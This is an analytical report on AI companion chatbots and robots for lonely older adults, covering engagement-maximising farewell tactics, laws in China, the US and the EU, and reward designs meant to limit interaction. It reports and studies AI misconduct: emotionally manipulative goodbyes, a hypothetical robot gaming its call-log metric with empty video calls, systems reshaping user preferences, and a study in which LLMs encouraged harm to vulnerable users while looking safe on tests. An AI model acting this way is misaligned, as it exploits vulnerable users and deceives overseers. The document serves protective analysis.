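Some of the extra messages came from people who were annoyed and wrote back to object, and others came from people who were being polite. Of those who answered the begging reply, 54% were courteous, and one person kept reassuring Jessie after saying that they had to go. In a sample of people who kept writing after any of the five replies, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. An engagement count would record all these messages as successes.

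An extra minute and a half does little harm, and a paid participant talking to Jessie for the first time may behave differently from someone at home. The larger concern is that users are unlikely to quit over the most effective tactic, the hint. People who read the begging or the arm-grabbing said they would be more likely to quit, but the hint made no difference. A company that compared versions by usage and cancellations would therefore keep the hint.

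### Companions that ask for care

In 2026, De Freitas proposed another reason people find it hard to leave. Psychologists distinguish attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, from caregiving, which leads them to comfort others. A companion that acts hurt when its user leaves could draw on both, because the user would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. De Freitas calls this the capture of the caregiving system and suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to look after.

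If this is right, a companion could displace human contact even when it gives the user little comfort, because the care she gives it leaves less for other people. A woman whose doll prompts her to hold and feed it might skip her card club because she feels the doll shouldn't be left alone all afternoon.

The existing evidence for this hypothesis is weak. De Freitas cites the farewell experiments as direct evidence, but the begging reply, which appeals most openly to care, kept people for the shortest time of the five replies. Guilt did not explain why people stayed after any of them. A 15-minute chat with a stranger may be too short to make anyone feel responsible, as De Freitas and colleagues had expected. Korean American users who felt guilty about neglecting their Hyodol had lived with it for months, but interviews with them can't show that guilt changed how often they saw other people.

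De Freitas derives two testable predictions. The first is that pleas should work better when an experiment increases people's attachment to the companion. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to talk to a companion for one day or three months, and it then says goodbye either neutrally or with a plea. If the plea adds 20 seconds to the conversation after one day and 90 seconds after three months, the difference would support the hypothesis. If it adds about 20 seconds in both cases, ordinary politeness would be a simpler explanation.

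The second prediction is that feeling responsible for the companion helps explain why some users see fewer people, even after researchers account for how much comfort they get from it. Testing this requires separate questions about receiving comfort and feeling responsible, as well as a count of human contacts over time. Even if the prediction holds, not every appeal for care would be harmful, since looking after something is part of what people enjoy about Paro and Hyodol.

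### Evidence from older users

Older people have taken part in very few of these experiments. MIT Media Lab's *Investigating how usage of chatbots for social and emotional purposes affects loneliness* describes a study aimed at older adults and states that the effects on them are not yet understood. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials, with 190 participants, that measured the effect of robots and other agents on loneliness. The estimated effect was a fall in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the trials can't establish whether the agents reduce loneliness or increase it.

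A survey from November 2026 has a larger sample but gives weaker evidence about causes. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and similar circumstances, the users scored 1.2 points lower on a three-question loneliness scale. The gap was 1.6 points among people with few human contacts and 0.7 among those with many. This resembles the Tokyo finding that people with fewer contacts improved more with a robot.

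Among users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier than others who used it equally often. This fits the earlier example of two women with identical usage logs. The survey used a non-random sample at a single point in time, so it can't show whether AI reduced loneliness or less lonely people were more willing to try it, or whether dependence caused loneliness or resulted from it.

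### From chatbots to robots in the home

The gap between wanting a companion and benefiting from it probably exists with robots too, because Kirk's participants were reacting to a way of talking that a robot can also use. The five women who had a RoBoHoN for 18 months showed a similar gap. An agency should therefore be wary of treating a person's wish to keep the robot as proof that it helps, and even more wary of judging the robot by the first week.

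The hint that keeps people from leaving would probably also work when spoken, since it relies only on curiosity. An older person may find a voice in her kitchen harder to ignore than text on a phone, though nobody seems to have tested this. Robots sometimes have a good reason to speak after a goodbye. "Before you go, your pills are on the table" tells the person something useful and lets her leave, whereas "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" withholds the information to make her stay.

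The lack of lasting benefit is less certain to carry over to isolated older adults. Kirk's participants came from the general population, and many probably had little loneliness to relieve, unlike those in the Tokyo trial. Unlike a student, a housebound woman of 88 may also have nobody to text, so the experiment that took ChatGPT away could exaggerate the displacement of human contact among the most isolated. It could also understate the harm, because someone who gets one phone call a week loses a great deal if that call stops.

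A robot's body may change the result in either direction. Much of Paro's effect came from having something soft to hold, which no chatbot offers, and a talking doll can combine that comfort with a chatbot's conversation. But speech brings problems that typing avoids. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews about a robot with a language model. The 17 people interviewed in London and 8 in Osaka liked the idea of its company but worried about slow replies, clumsy turn-taking and shallow conversation. Those faults could make a robot less comforting than a chatbot and easier to give up.

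Leaving a robot also differs from leaving a chatbot. A chatbot user can close the app, and the goodbye experiments measured how long people took to do so. Someone who says goodnight to ElliQ still shares a flat with it, and it can speak first in the morning. None of these experiments compared a companion that speaks first with one that waits, so they don't show how a lonely person would respond to a robot that starts more than twenty conversations a day.

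## Laws that restrict engagement goals

Lawmakers wrote most rules on AI companions with chatbots in mind, though the wording often fits talking robots too. These rules usually require companies to disclose that the companion is a machine and to respond when a user mentions suicide. China also prohibits companies from pursuing specific goals with users of any age. The European Union bans some ways of exploiting older people, whatever the company intended.

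### China's forbidden goals

China's Interim Measures on AI services that imitate people have been in force since 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the full text into Japanese. Article 10 prohibits providers from adopting "service goals" of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, or encouraging addiction and dependence.

Article 10 doesn't forbid an engagement goal itself. A company that rewards its robot for minutes of conversation can say that it wants pleasant conversations and that any dependence is accidental. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes Chen Liang, a law dean, who expects the Measures to move companies away from excessive engagement. They may, but companies can still count interactions and try to increase them.

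Article 8 concerns conduct, and its translators disagree about what counts as a breach. In City-Yuwa's version, a provider breaks the rule by pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Economic Information Daily lists dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. A woman who panics whenever her robot is offline but still sees her friends every week has a case under the second reading but probably not under the first, which would also require evidence that her relationships had suffered.

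Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, which suits a chatbot better than a robot. If each of ElliQ's 45 daily interactions lasted 45 seconds, as in 2020, they would total 34 minutes spread over the whole day. The robot could speak to someone every half hour for a year without triggering a reminder. Separately, a provider that notices signs of over-dependence must prominently remind the user that the replies come from AI, which someone attached to a robot usually knows already.

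Article 19's rule on leaving is more useful. When a user asks to stop, by voice or otherwise, the provider must end the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by prolonging the exchange. That seems to rule out most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including the hint that the companion has one more thing to say. It is less clear what counts as leaving a robot that stays in the room, since a user who says goodnight may want silence until morning or only an end to that conversation.

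Article 15 requires companies to guide older users on healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond promptly when they ask for help. Article 6 encourages companies to expand companionship services for older users.

### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), a draft published on 27 December 2025, was stricter in several places.

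| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden goals | "Design goals" | "Service goals" |
| Dependence | Provider must assess how dependent users are | Provider must be able to warn of over-dependence |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Forbidden | No specific ban |
| Threat of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | Provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
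| Fines | None specified | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases, up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

The change from "design goals" to "service goals" may widen the ban. A company that alters its robot every few weeks could adopt a banned goal long after the original design, and the final wording covers that case more naturally. But the final text no longer expressly requires providers to assess dependence, so they may be less likely to know whether they are causing it.

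The proposed ban on imitating relatives would have mattered most for dolls. It clearly covered a robot that speaks in the voice of a woman's dead husband, and it might have covered a doll like Hyodol, which plays a grandchild without copying a real one. The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors, so older people can keep a comfort that many of them like, but companies can also keep appealing to their family feelings.

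The new law also led the apps Doubao and Qwen to shut down their customised personas around 15 July, with only ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives. The Measures require notice before a service ends but set no minimum period, so a robot company could give its customers equally little time.

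### Disclosure and emergencies in New York and California

Mondaq reports that New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must come at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. A robot can speak it aloud. This notice would have been false for BOCCO emo in Tokyo, where human operators wrote the replies.

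The New York Legislature's *New York § 1701* sets the other main duty, which is to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Neither section restricts the companion's goals. If ElliQ gave its daily notice and had a crisis protocol, its makers could still reward it for every extra minute of use.

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026, with annual reports due from July 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It requires a suicide protocol, but operators have to disclose that a companion is AI only if a reasonable person might think it is human. A robot that resembles a talking lamp would probably not require disclosure, even if a user with advanced dementia mistook it for a human, because the test does not depend on what that particular user believes.

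An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Unpredictable rewards, like those of a slot machine, can keep people trying long after they would otherwise stop. An analysis by the California Legislature describes this version as covering features that "foster addictive engagement" and requiring regular independent audits. The bill the governor signed in 2025 included neither the engagement clause nor the audits.

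The clause would have been hard to apply to a companion robot, because even a pill reminder or a cheerful good morning encourages interaction. A court would have had to separate prompts that help the user from those that increase usage, and the same sentence can do both. Even so, the clause would have given plaintiffs a reason to ask why the robot spoke so often, which SB 243 no longer does.

In 2026, other states restricted manipulative techniques only for children. Just Security reports that Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, both effective on 1 January 2027, bar reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment when the user is a minor. New York's legislature has passed a similar bill, S9051B, which prohibits features including flattery and emotional appeals for under-18s, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Hyodol's line about waiting all day for its owner to come home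 would be hard to defend under such a rule if the owner were a minor. Older adults have no equivalent protection, even in Washington, where Medicaid pays for ElliQ.

### Europe's ban on exploiting age

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't need to prove intent.

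The other conditions are hard to meet. The widow described earlier has a robot that learns to speak to her at nine in the evening, when she misses her husband. A regulator would have to show that the robot exploited a vulnerability due to her age or situation, and that she behaved materially differently as a result, for example by no longer ringing her friend. The regulator would also have to show that the harm was significant, or likely to be. A year of withdrawal from everyone she knows would probably be enough, but losing one weekly call might not be.

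The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU, and 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) in China. An order to stop the service would hurt a Chinese provider far more than the fine.

European lawmakers are still discussing how to classify AI companions. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament want to list them as high-risk.

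### A talking lamp and a silent seal

None of these laws has a separate category for companion robots in older people's homes, so coverage depends on each definition.

| Law | Does it cover a talking tabletop robot? | Does it cover a robot seal without speech? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Yes, if it offers continuing emotional interaction in a human manner | Probably not, since it imitates an animal |
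| New York | Yes, if it has all three features in the definition | No, it asks no questions |
| California's SB 243 | Yes, if it can meet social needs | No, it has no natural-language interface |
| EU ban on exploitation | Yes, if its software is an AI system | Probably, if it learns from its user |

According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, New York's law covers systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. ElliQ has all three features if it asks how someone feels without being prompted. A version that only answered direct requests would fall outside the law, however attached its owner became. The definition therefore gives companies a small incentive to build robots that don't ask about emotions unprompted.

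California's definition has no such requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* does exempt some voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. A company that advertises its robot as a companion would have difficulty meeting both conditions, although short summaries of the law can give the impression that every stand-alone device is exempt.

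Most of these laws leave out Paro, which is defensible because it has few ways to keep people interacting. But a robot pet could learn to cry whenever its owner got ready to go out, and only the European ban would be likely to apply.

### When a public agency supplies the robot

If a city buys 200 robots and distributes them, it may be unclear who has to obey the law. A robot may involve a manufacturer, the owner of its language model and the welfare office that enrols users, and only the first two can change how it behaves. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's Measures for not making clear whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

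New York's law covers both operators and providers of AI companions. Intuition Robotics is the obvious party to hold responsible for ElliQ, but the Office for the Aging, which gives the robot to users, could arguably count as a provider. California's law raises the same question because it defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The European ban is clearer because it covers the use of a prohibited system as well as its sale, and the Act's definition of a user organisation includes public authorities.

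A practical advantage of public supply is that an agency ordering hundreds of robots can make access to records, including the reward function, a condition of the contract. A person who buys one robot in a shop has little chance of seeing its reward function.

### Proving a forbidden goal

An inspector can easily check disclosure by switching the robot on and listening for the notice. An engagement goal is much harder to prove, because it need not appear in the robot's code or in any other document.

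Suppose a company tests two greetings. With the first, users average 40 interactions a day with the robot and four phone calls a week to other people. With the second, they average 50 interactions and three calls. The company adopts the second greeting and records that users preferred it. An inspector with both sets of figures can argue that the company accepted less human contact to get more use, and perhaps that this was its goal.

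If the company never counted phone calls, the file shows only that the greeting was popular. A ban on engagement goals can therefore give a company a reason not to measure harm. The European test reduces this problem because it looks at effects, but someone still has to measure them.

The useful records would be past versions of the reward function, instructions given to the language model, product test results with the measure that decided each test, and staff targets. Interaction logs should also show who started each exchange. Patents and sales brochures are weaker evidence. A brochure that advertises 45 interactions a day shows that the company values engagement, but not that it wants dependence.

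China's authorities have the best access to such records. Providers must keep logs, register their algorithms and submit a safety assessment before launch. Provincial officials review the assessments every year and can inspect a company on site. The assessment covers how long people use the service, their ages and protections for older people. But Just Security notes that emotional dependence is not a separate category, so a provider could complete the assessment without stating how many users are dependent.

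段 and colleagues write that companion robots may need an expert ethics review under separate rules from April 2026, because they can strongly affect people's emotions. Reviewers could ask for a robot's reward function before launch, but they would learn nothing about later updates.

Users in China can copy their own interaction data. With a user's permission, her daughter could use the log to count how often the robot spoke first, but not to find out why. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, which include software that recognises emotions from faces or voices. A robot without such software might have no logs for a regulator to examine.

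American users depend more on the courts. SB 243 lets people sue if a breach harms them, but not over an engagement clause that the legislature removed. Product liability law may offer another route. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case in which a federal court let claims about Character.AI's design go forward under that law. A similar suit over a robot could force its maker to hand over internal records, but only after someone had been hurt and could afford a lawyer.

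### Standards on robot ethics

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, deals with dependence more directly than most laws do. It treats addiction to robots as an ethical hazard and casts doubt on whether an emotional bond with a robot is desirable, particularly for children and older people. Designers are supposed to identify and reduce such hazards, as they would physical ones. The guide is voluntary, but a public agency could make it a contract requirement and ask to see the hazard assessment.

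*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry announced on 2 December 2026 that it plans a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The standard would limit "excessive emotional companionship", forbid designs that induce emotional dependence, and require a single control that switches off the robot's emotional mode. The ministry is consulting until 9 December on whether to begin the project, and has not yet set numerical limits, although the Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) calls these draft rules.

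The off switch would be the easiest of these requirements to check, and it might help someone who wants a robot to give pill reminders but not express affection. But the standard would apply only to humanoids, so it would cover Pepper but not a talking lamp or a robot seal. Whether it covered a child-shaped doll would depend on how the ministry defines a humanoid.

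## How to limit an objective that rewards interaction

A law or contract can forbid an engagement goal, but engineers still have to decide what to reward the robot for. They can limit the reward itself, so that extra interaction earns nothing, or add a separate rule that learning can't change. They can also reward something other than interaction. All of these approaches can fail, and a robot that learns by trial and error can learn to get around them without anyone intending it to.

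### A cap and a floor

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman lives alone and spends about 60 minutes a day with other people, in person or by phone. Her robot can learn one of three policies. Under the quiet policy, it mostly leaves her alone. Under the sociable policy, it offers a chat at breakfast and a word game after lunch, and suggests that she ring her sister. Under the clinging policy, it tells her stories all evening, and she stops answering the phone.

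The table shows each policy's score under four rewards. The penalty subtracts $w$ points for each minute that human contact falls short of 60.

| Policy | Robot minutes | Human minutes | One point per minute | Cap at 45 | Penalty, no cap | Cap and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sociable | 45 | 62 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Clinging | 120 | 40 | 120 | 45 | 120 − 20*w* | 45 − 20*w* |

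A robot that earns a point per minute learns the clinging policy. With a cap at 45 points, the clinging and sociable policies earn the same reward, so the robot may learn either, perhaps whichever it tries first. Caps have a similar weakness in language models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that capping a reward made models exploit it less, but also gave the best answers the same reward as acceptable ones.

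Without a cap, the penalty works only if it is large enough. The clinging policy reduces human contact by 20 minutes, so the sociable policy scores higher only if $120 - 20w < 45$, or $w > 3.75$. The designer would have to count a lost minute with people as almost four minutes with the robot. If a better storyteller held her attention for 200 minutes, the weight would have to exceed 7.75.

Used together, the cap and the penalty give

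$$R = \min(m, 45) - w\,\max(0,\ 60 - h)$$

where $m$ is minutes with the robot and $h$ is minutes with people. The sociable policy now wins at any positive weight, because the cap takes away the gain from clinging and the penalty breaks the tie. The cap still has to be in roughly the right place. At 90 minutes, the weight would have to exceed 2.25.

A designer could instead make the 60 minutes an absolute requirement. This also selects the sociable policy, without the need to choose a weight, but it fails when no policy can meet the requirement. If her sister dies and human contact falls by 30 minutes under every policy, the robot has no permitted way to behave, whereas the cap and penalty would still rank the sociable policy first. Neither version rewards the robot for raising her contact above 60 minutes, so someone who was isolated to begin with would need a higher minimum.

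### Caps in other systems

The reward in Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, has a cap of this kind. It counts the seconds a person spends brushing, subtracts those spent pressing too hard, and stops at 180 to avoid encouraging over-brushing (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*). A penalty also lowers the reward for sending a message when the app has sent many recently. It starts once the app has used about half of its chances to message a person in the past week if that person already brushes well, and about 80% otherwise. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the main trial, in which 70 people used the app for 70 days each.

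Brushing is easier to cap than conversation, because dentists recommend two minutes and nobody can recommend a number of minutes with a robot.

A badly designed cap on interaction can become a target. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) describes a reward for a robot that helps people with dementia talk about their memories. The robot gains 15 points when it has used all its memory prompts or reached 50 rounds of conversation, and loses 200 points if the session stops early. It gains nothing from a 51st round, but if a tired person gives up at round 30, it loses more than 13 times the bonus. Other terms in the reward reflect the person's mood and confusion, which should reduce the pressure to carry on. A robot in a lonely person's home should not lose points when the person ends a conversation.

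Capping the reward for interaction below the reward for a robot's task doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had artificial needs, and relieving them could earn at most 0.75 points per attempt. Completing the task could earn more than that on every layout Metoyer checked. When the agents had a button that reset their needs, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and still finish the task, but the learning algorithm failed to find that strategy. With a penalty of 0.1 points per press, the agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

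These experiments used small grid worlds, so their numbers can't be applied to homes. But some social robots have simulated needs, and a robot whose need for company subsides with every perfunctory reply has something similar to Metoyer's button.

### How a robot could game the call log

The floor on human contact works only if the robot's record of that contact is accurate. Calls the robot places are the easiest contacts to log. Suppose the clinging policy also opens a 20-minute video call to the daughter's tablet every afternoon, whether or not anyone is in the room. The robot logs 60 minutes of human contact, although the woman still gets 40, so the penalty disappears. With the cap, the clinging policy ties with the sociable one again. Without the cap, it scores 120 and wins at any penalty weight.

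The robot only has to learn that days with an open line earn more reward; it doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone. It could also shift contact from places it can't observe to places it can. If a doorstep chat with a neighbour doesn't count towards the reward but a phone call to her does, the robot earns more reward by suggesting the call.

Rewarding a call only when both people speak would prevent empty calls. A small penalty for each call might discourage pointless ones, but its size would matter, as it did in Metoyer's experiment, and too large a penalty would also stop useful calls. A safer approach would be to keep at least one measure of human contact out of the reward, such as the daughter's answers to an occasional question, so that the robot never learns to raise it.

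### What the reward leaves out

Even an accurate log covers only part of the woman's life. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose reward includes some of the things a person cares about and omits others. Resources in their model are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. They prove that everything the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible level if the reward always rises with the things it includes and the robot's optimisation settles on a final state.

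For a companion robot, one limited resource is the number of hours in the day. A penalty that protected only human contact would still let the robot take extra minutes from the woman's sleep, walks or piano practice. The proof requires a reward that keeps rising, and a cap breaks that condition because the robot gains nothing by taking more of her day after it has its 45 minutes. This is a better argument for a cap than the worked example because it also covers losses nobody thought to measure.

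The theorem assumes a robot powerful enough to maximize its reward. Paro could hardly reduce anyone's sleep to the minimum, but a talking robot has more ways to keep someone up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by revising the reward periodically. A care worker could ask every few months how the woman spends her days, and add a penalty for late nights if she has started going to bed at 2 a.m.

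### Rewarding goals and handovers

Instead of limiting a reward for interaction, designers can reward the robot for goals that the user chose. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, give each user $i$ a separate reward:

$$r_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, U_{i,k}$$

Each $U$ scores how well the outcome meets one of the user's goals or preferences, and each $w$ is the weight given to that score. A score can level off at 10,000 steps or fall when the user gets too many notifications, and users can change their goals at any time. In simulations, this method served users' goals better than a method that ignored those goals.

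An older woman who sets the robot's goals herself might choose two calls a week to her sister, a walk on dry days and at most four reminders a day. Once she has met her goals, further conversation adds nothing to the robot's reward. ElliQ already asks for consent before it takes up a goal, but that doesn't determine how its software measures success. User-chosen goals also fail if the person asks for the wrong thing. If her only goal is "keep me company all evening", the robot is again rewarded for engagement.

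A related approach is to reward the robot for giving the least help that works. The dementia-care robot in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) loses the most reward when a person completes a step only after direct verbal instructions, and less when a gentler prompt is enough. A companion robot could earn more when a woman phones her sister unprompted than when she needs three reminders. But if the penalty for helping is too large, the robot may withhold help she needs.

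Designers could also reward the robot for handing a conversation to a person. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that AI companions work best as a temporary bridge to human relationships. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a companion join in with family or friends, where it could help people talk to one another.

Even a seemingly large handover bonus can fail if the robot also earns reward for talking. Suppose each minute of talk is worth 1 point and a phone call to a friend is worth 30. If the robot suggests the call after five minutes, it earns 35 points, then nothing while the user is on the phone. If it keeps her talking for the whole hour, it earns 60. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can make a system stay at that step permanently. The robot should therefore earn the bonus but no reward for the conversation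 before it.

A handover also needs someone willing to receive it. A robot rewarded for each call could ring a user's daughter six times a day until she stops answering. A user with nobody to call would need a volunteer or a paid befriender, and no reward function can provide one.

### Limits on who starts and how often

Another way to discourage interruptions is to give the robot no reward for exchanges it starts. If ElliQ followed this rule, about 60% of its interactions would earn no reward. But a robot whose objective includes future reward can prompt the user to start an exchange. It might tell a user in the evening that it has news about her street, then earn a reward when she asks about it in the morning.

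This rule would also work badly for people who seldom start conversations. Someone with depression or dementia may enjoy a chat but never begin one, and the robot's objective would give it no incentive to approach them. For people who can use one, a physical control would make clear who started an exchange. One resident in *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a study in which older adults designed robot behaviour at home, wanted a button to call the robot.

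Fixed limits on prompts are simpler to check, because they apply even if the reward is badly designed. Paro's session limits worked this way, and staff enforced them. There is also a practical reason to limit prompts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks, and warns that prompting people too often can burden them and make them disengage.

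Even with a cap on prompts, a robot rewarded for minutes of conversation will use the prompts it has on whatever keeps the person talking longest. Six prompts that each lead to 20 minutes of conversation add up to two hours, the same total as under the clinging policy. Quiet hours have a similar gap, since the robot can start a long story ten minutes before they begin. They also need an exception for emergencies, which a company could stretch to cover ordinary wellness tips.

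The simplest design doesn't learn from engagement. *Robot to support older people to live independently* (2021) describes ARI, a home robot designed to look for its user once a set time has passed since their last interaction. An inspector can read that rule and know roughly when the robot will approach. The robot won't learn to seek more and more interaction, but it also won't adapt to its user's routine, such as a regular afternoon nap.

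A fixed rule can also serve an engagement goal. ARI's timer doesn't detect whether the person spent the afternoon staring at the wall or enjoying a book. The company could still choose each new script based on how much people used the last one.

### When more use means less benefit

Even a company that cares only about its users can misread heavy use. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

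Their model gives a person two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals, while the thoughtful self judges what the person really gains. Suppose the items are a robot's stories. While the woman is still interested, each story is worth $\bar v$ to her thoughtful self, and it costs her $W$, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each story, she stays interested with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self keeps her listening to each further story with probability $p$. If she chooses to listen at all, the expected number of stories $T$ and her expected benefit $S$ are

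$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

As an invented example, let $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. If the stories have no impulsive pull, so that $p = 0$, she hears 5 stories and gains 5 points of benefit. If the company makes the stories better, raising $q$ to 0.9, she hears 10 and gains 10 points. If it instead ends each story on a cliffhanger, raising $p$ to 5/6, the log still records 10 stories, but her benefit falls to zero.

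Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the impulsive pull, the setting that produces the most use leaves the user with no benefit. In their example where stronger pull comes with better content, the benefit may rise at first, but it is also gone at the setting that produces the most use. Beyond that setting, the user quits.

In the model, people protect themselves by staying away when they expect taking part to leave them worse off. That is harder when a robot in a woman's kitchen speaks first, because she can't stay away from the room. She could end up worse off than with no robot and still appear in the log as a keen user.

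The right limit also depends on $W$, the value of her alternatives. If she is housebound and has little else to do, $W$ might be only 0.2. The ten stories with cliffhangers would then be worth 8 points to her instead of nothing, so a limit that suits a woman with a card club could be too strict for her. But the robot may have helped to lower $W$. If her friends stopped calling because she never answered, her evenings without the robot are worse than they used to be, which makes the robot look more valuable.

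### When the robot changes what its user wants

A robot can also change the preferences by which people judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at time $t$, including everything that affects how they rate the system's actions. A robot that tries to please its user at every moment maximises

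$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the robot's action. The robot can raise this total by doing what the person likes, or by changing $\theta$ so that the person likes what it does.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it makes him a believer who awards 100 points for each one after that. The system is ahead by the third, so it learns to convert him, although he would have objected before he became a believer.

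A companion robot could do something similar with company. A woman might at first regret the evenings she spends with the robot instead of a friend. Two months later, she is out of the habit of seeing people, finds them tiring and rates her evenings with the robot as lovely. Her answer to a satisfaction survey is honest, but the robot helped form the preferences behind it, so the survey can't show whether the robot met her wishes or replaced them.

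Relying on a user's earlier wishes also has problems. A woman whose husband has just died may want company every evening for the first month, but a robot that always served that wish could hold her back when she was ready to go out again. Judging the robot by her final wishes gives it even more freedom to shape them. Making it plan less far ahead prevents it from influencing her slowly, but it may then miss long-term harm and keep using tricks that please her tonight while wearing away her trust.

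Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found flaws in all of them. One of the most cautious allows the robot to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no robot. This objective is hard to object to, but in some cases it permits the robot only to do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

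A penalty for changing people's preferences can help, at least in simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested one on a system that recommends content. The penalty lowered the system's score from 7.49 to 5.28 when measured against the preferences it had induced, but raised it from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured against the preferences users had at the start. A real robot would have to estimate those initial preferences, and the penalty could also discourage welcome changes, such as a new interest in painting.

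Average satisfaction can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In a therapy setting, some users were described in ways that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Extra safety training helped little but made the models look better on safety tests. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real ones. It suggests that a company that tests a companion robot on confident volunteers could miss what the robot does with its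 most dependent users.

### Limits and the people with least company

A robot can help people only if they use it, and a limit on use could take comfort from those who have the least. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to one-sided attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. In the Tokyo trial, the people with the fewest contacts seemed to improve most, though that evidence was weak. If a housebound man's only conversation of the day is with his robot, it seems cruel to end it after 45 minutes because an engineer thought that was enough.

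A cap on reward can leave the user free to keep talking. They can talk to the robot for four hours and get kind answers throughout, but the robot earns no reward for trying to get a fifth. The user loses only the robot's attempts to keep them talking after they want to stop. A cap on access, which makes the robot refuse to talk, takes comfort away and needs a much stronger justification.

The objection is stronger against limits on prompts, because some people will use a robot only if it speaks first. A silent robot could seem respectful while leaving a withdrawn person alone all day. For that person, it makes sense to allow more prompts and reward the first few minutes of interaction, then stop the reward at a modest level. A cap on the reward already does this, but a rule that gives no credit for exchanges the robot starts would leave those first minutes unrewarded.

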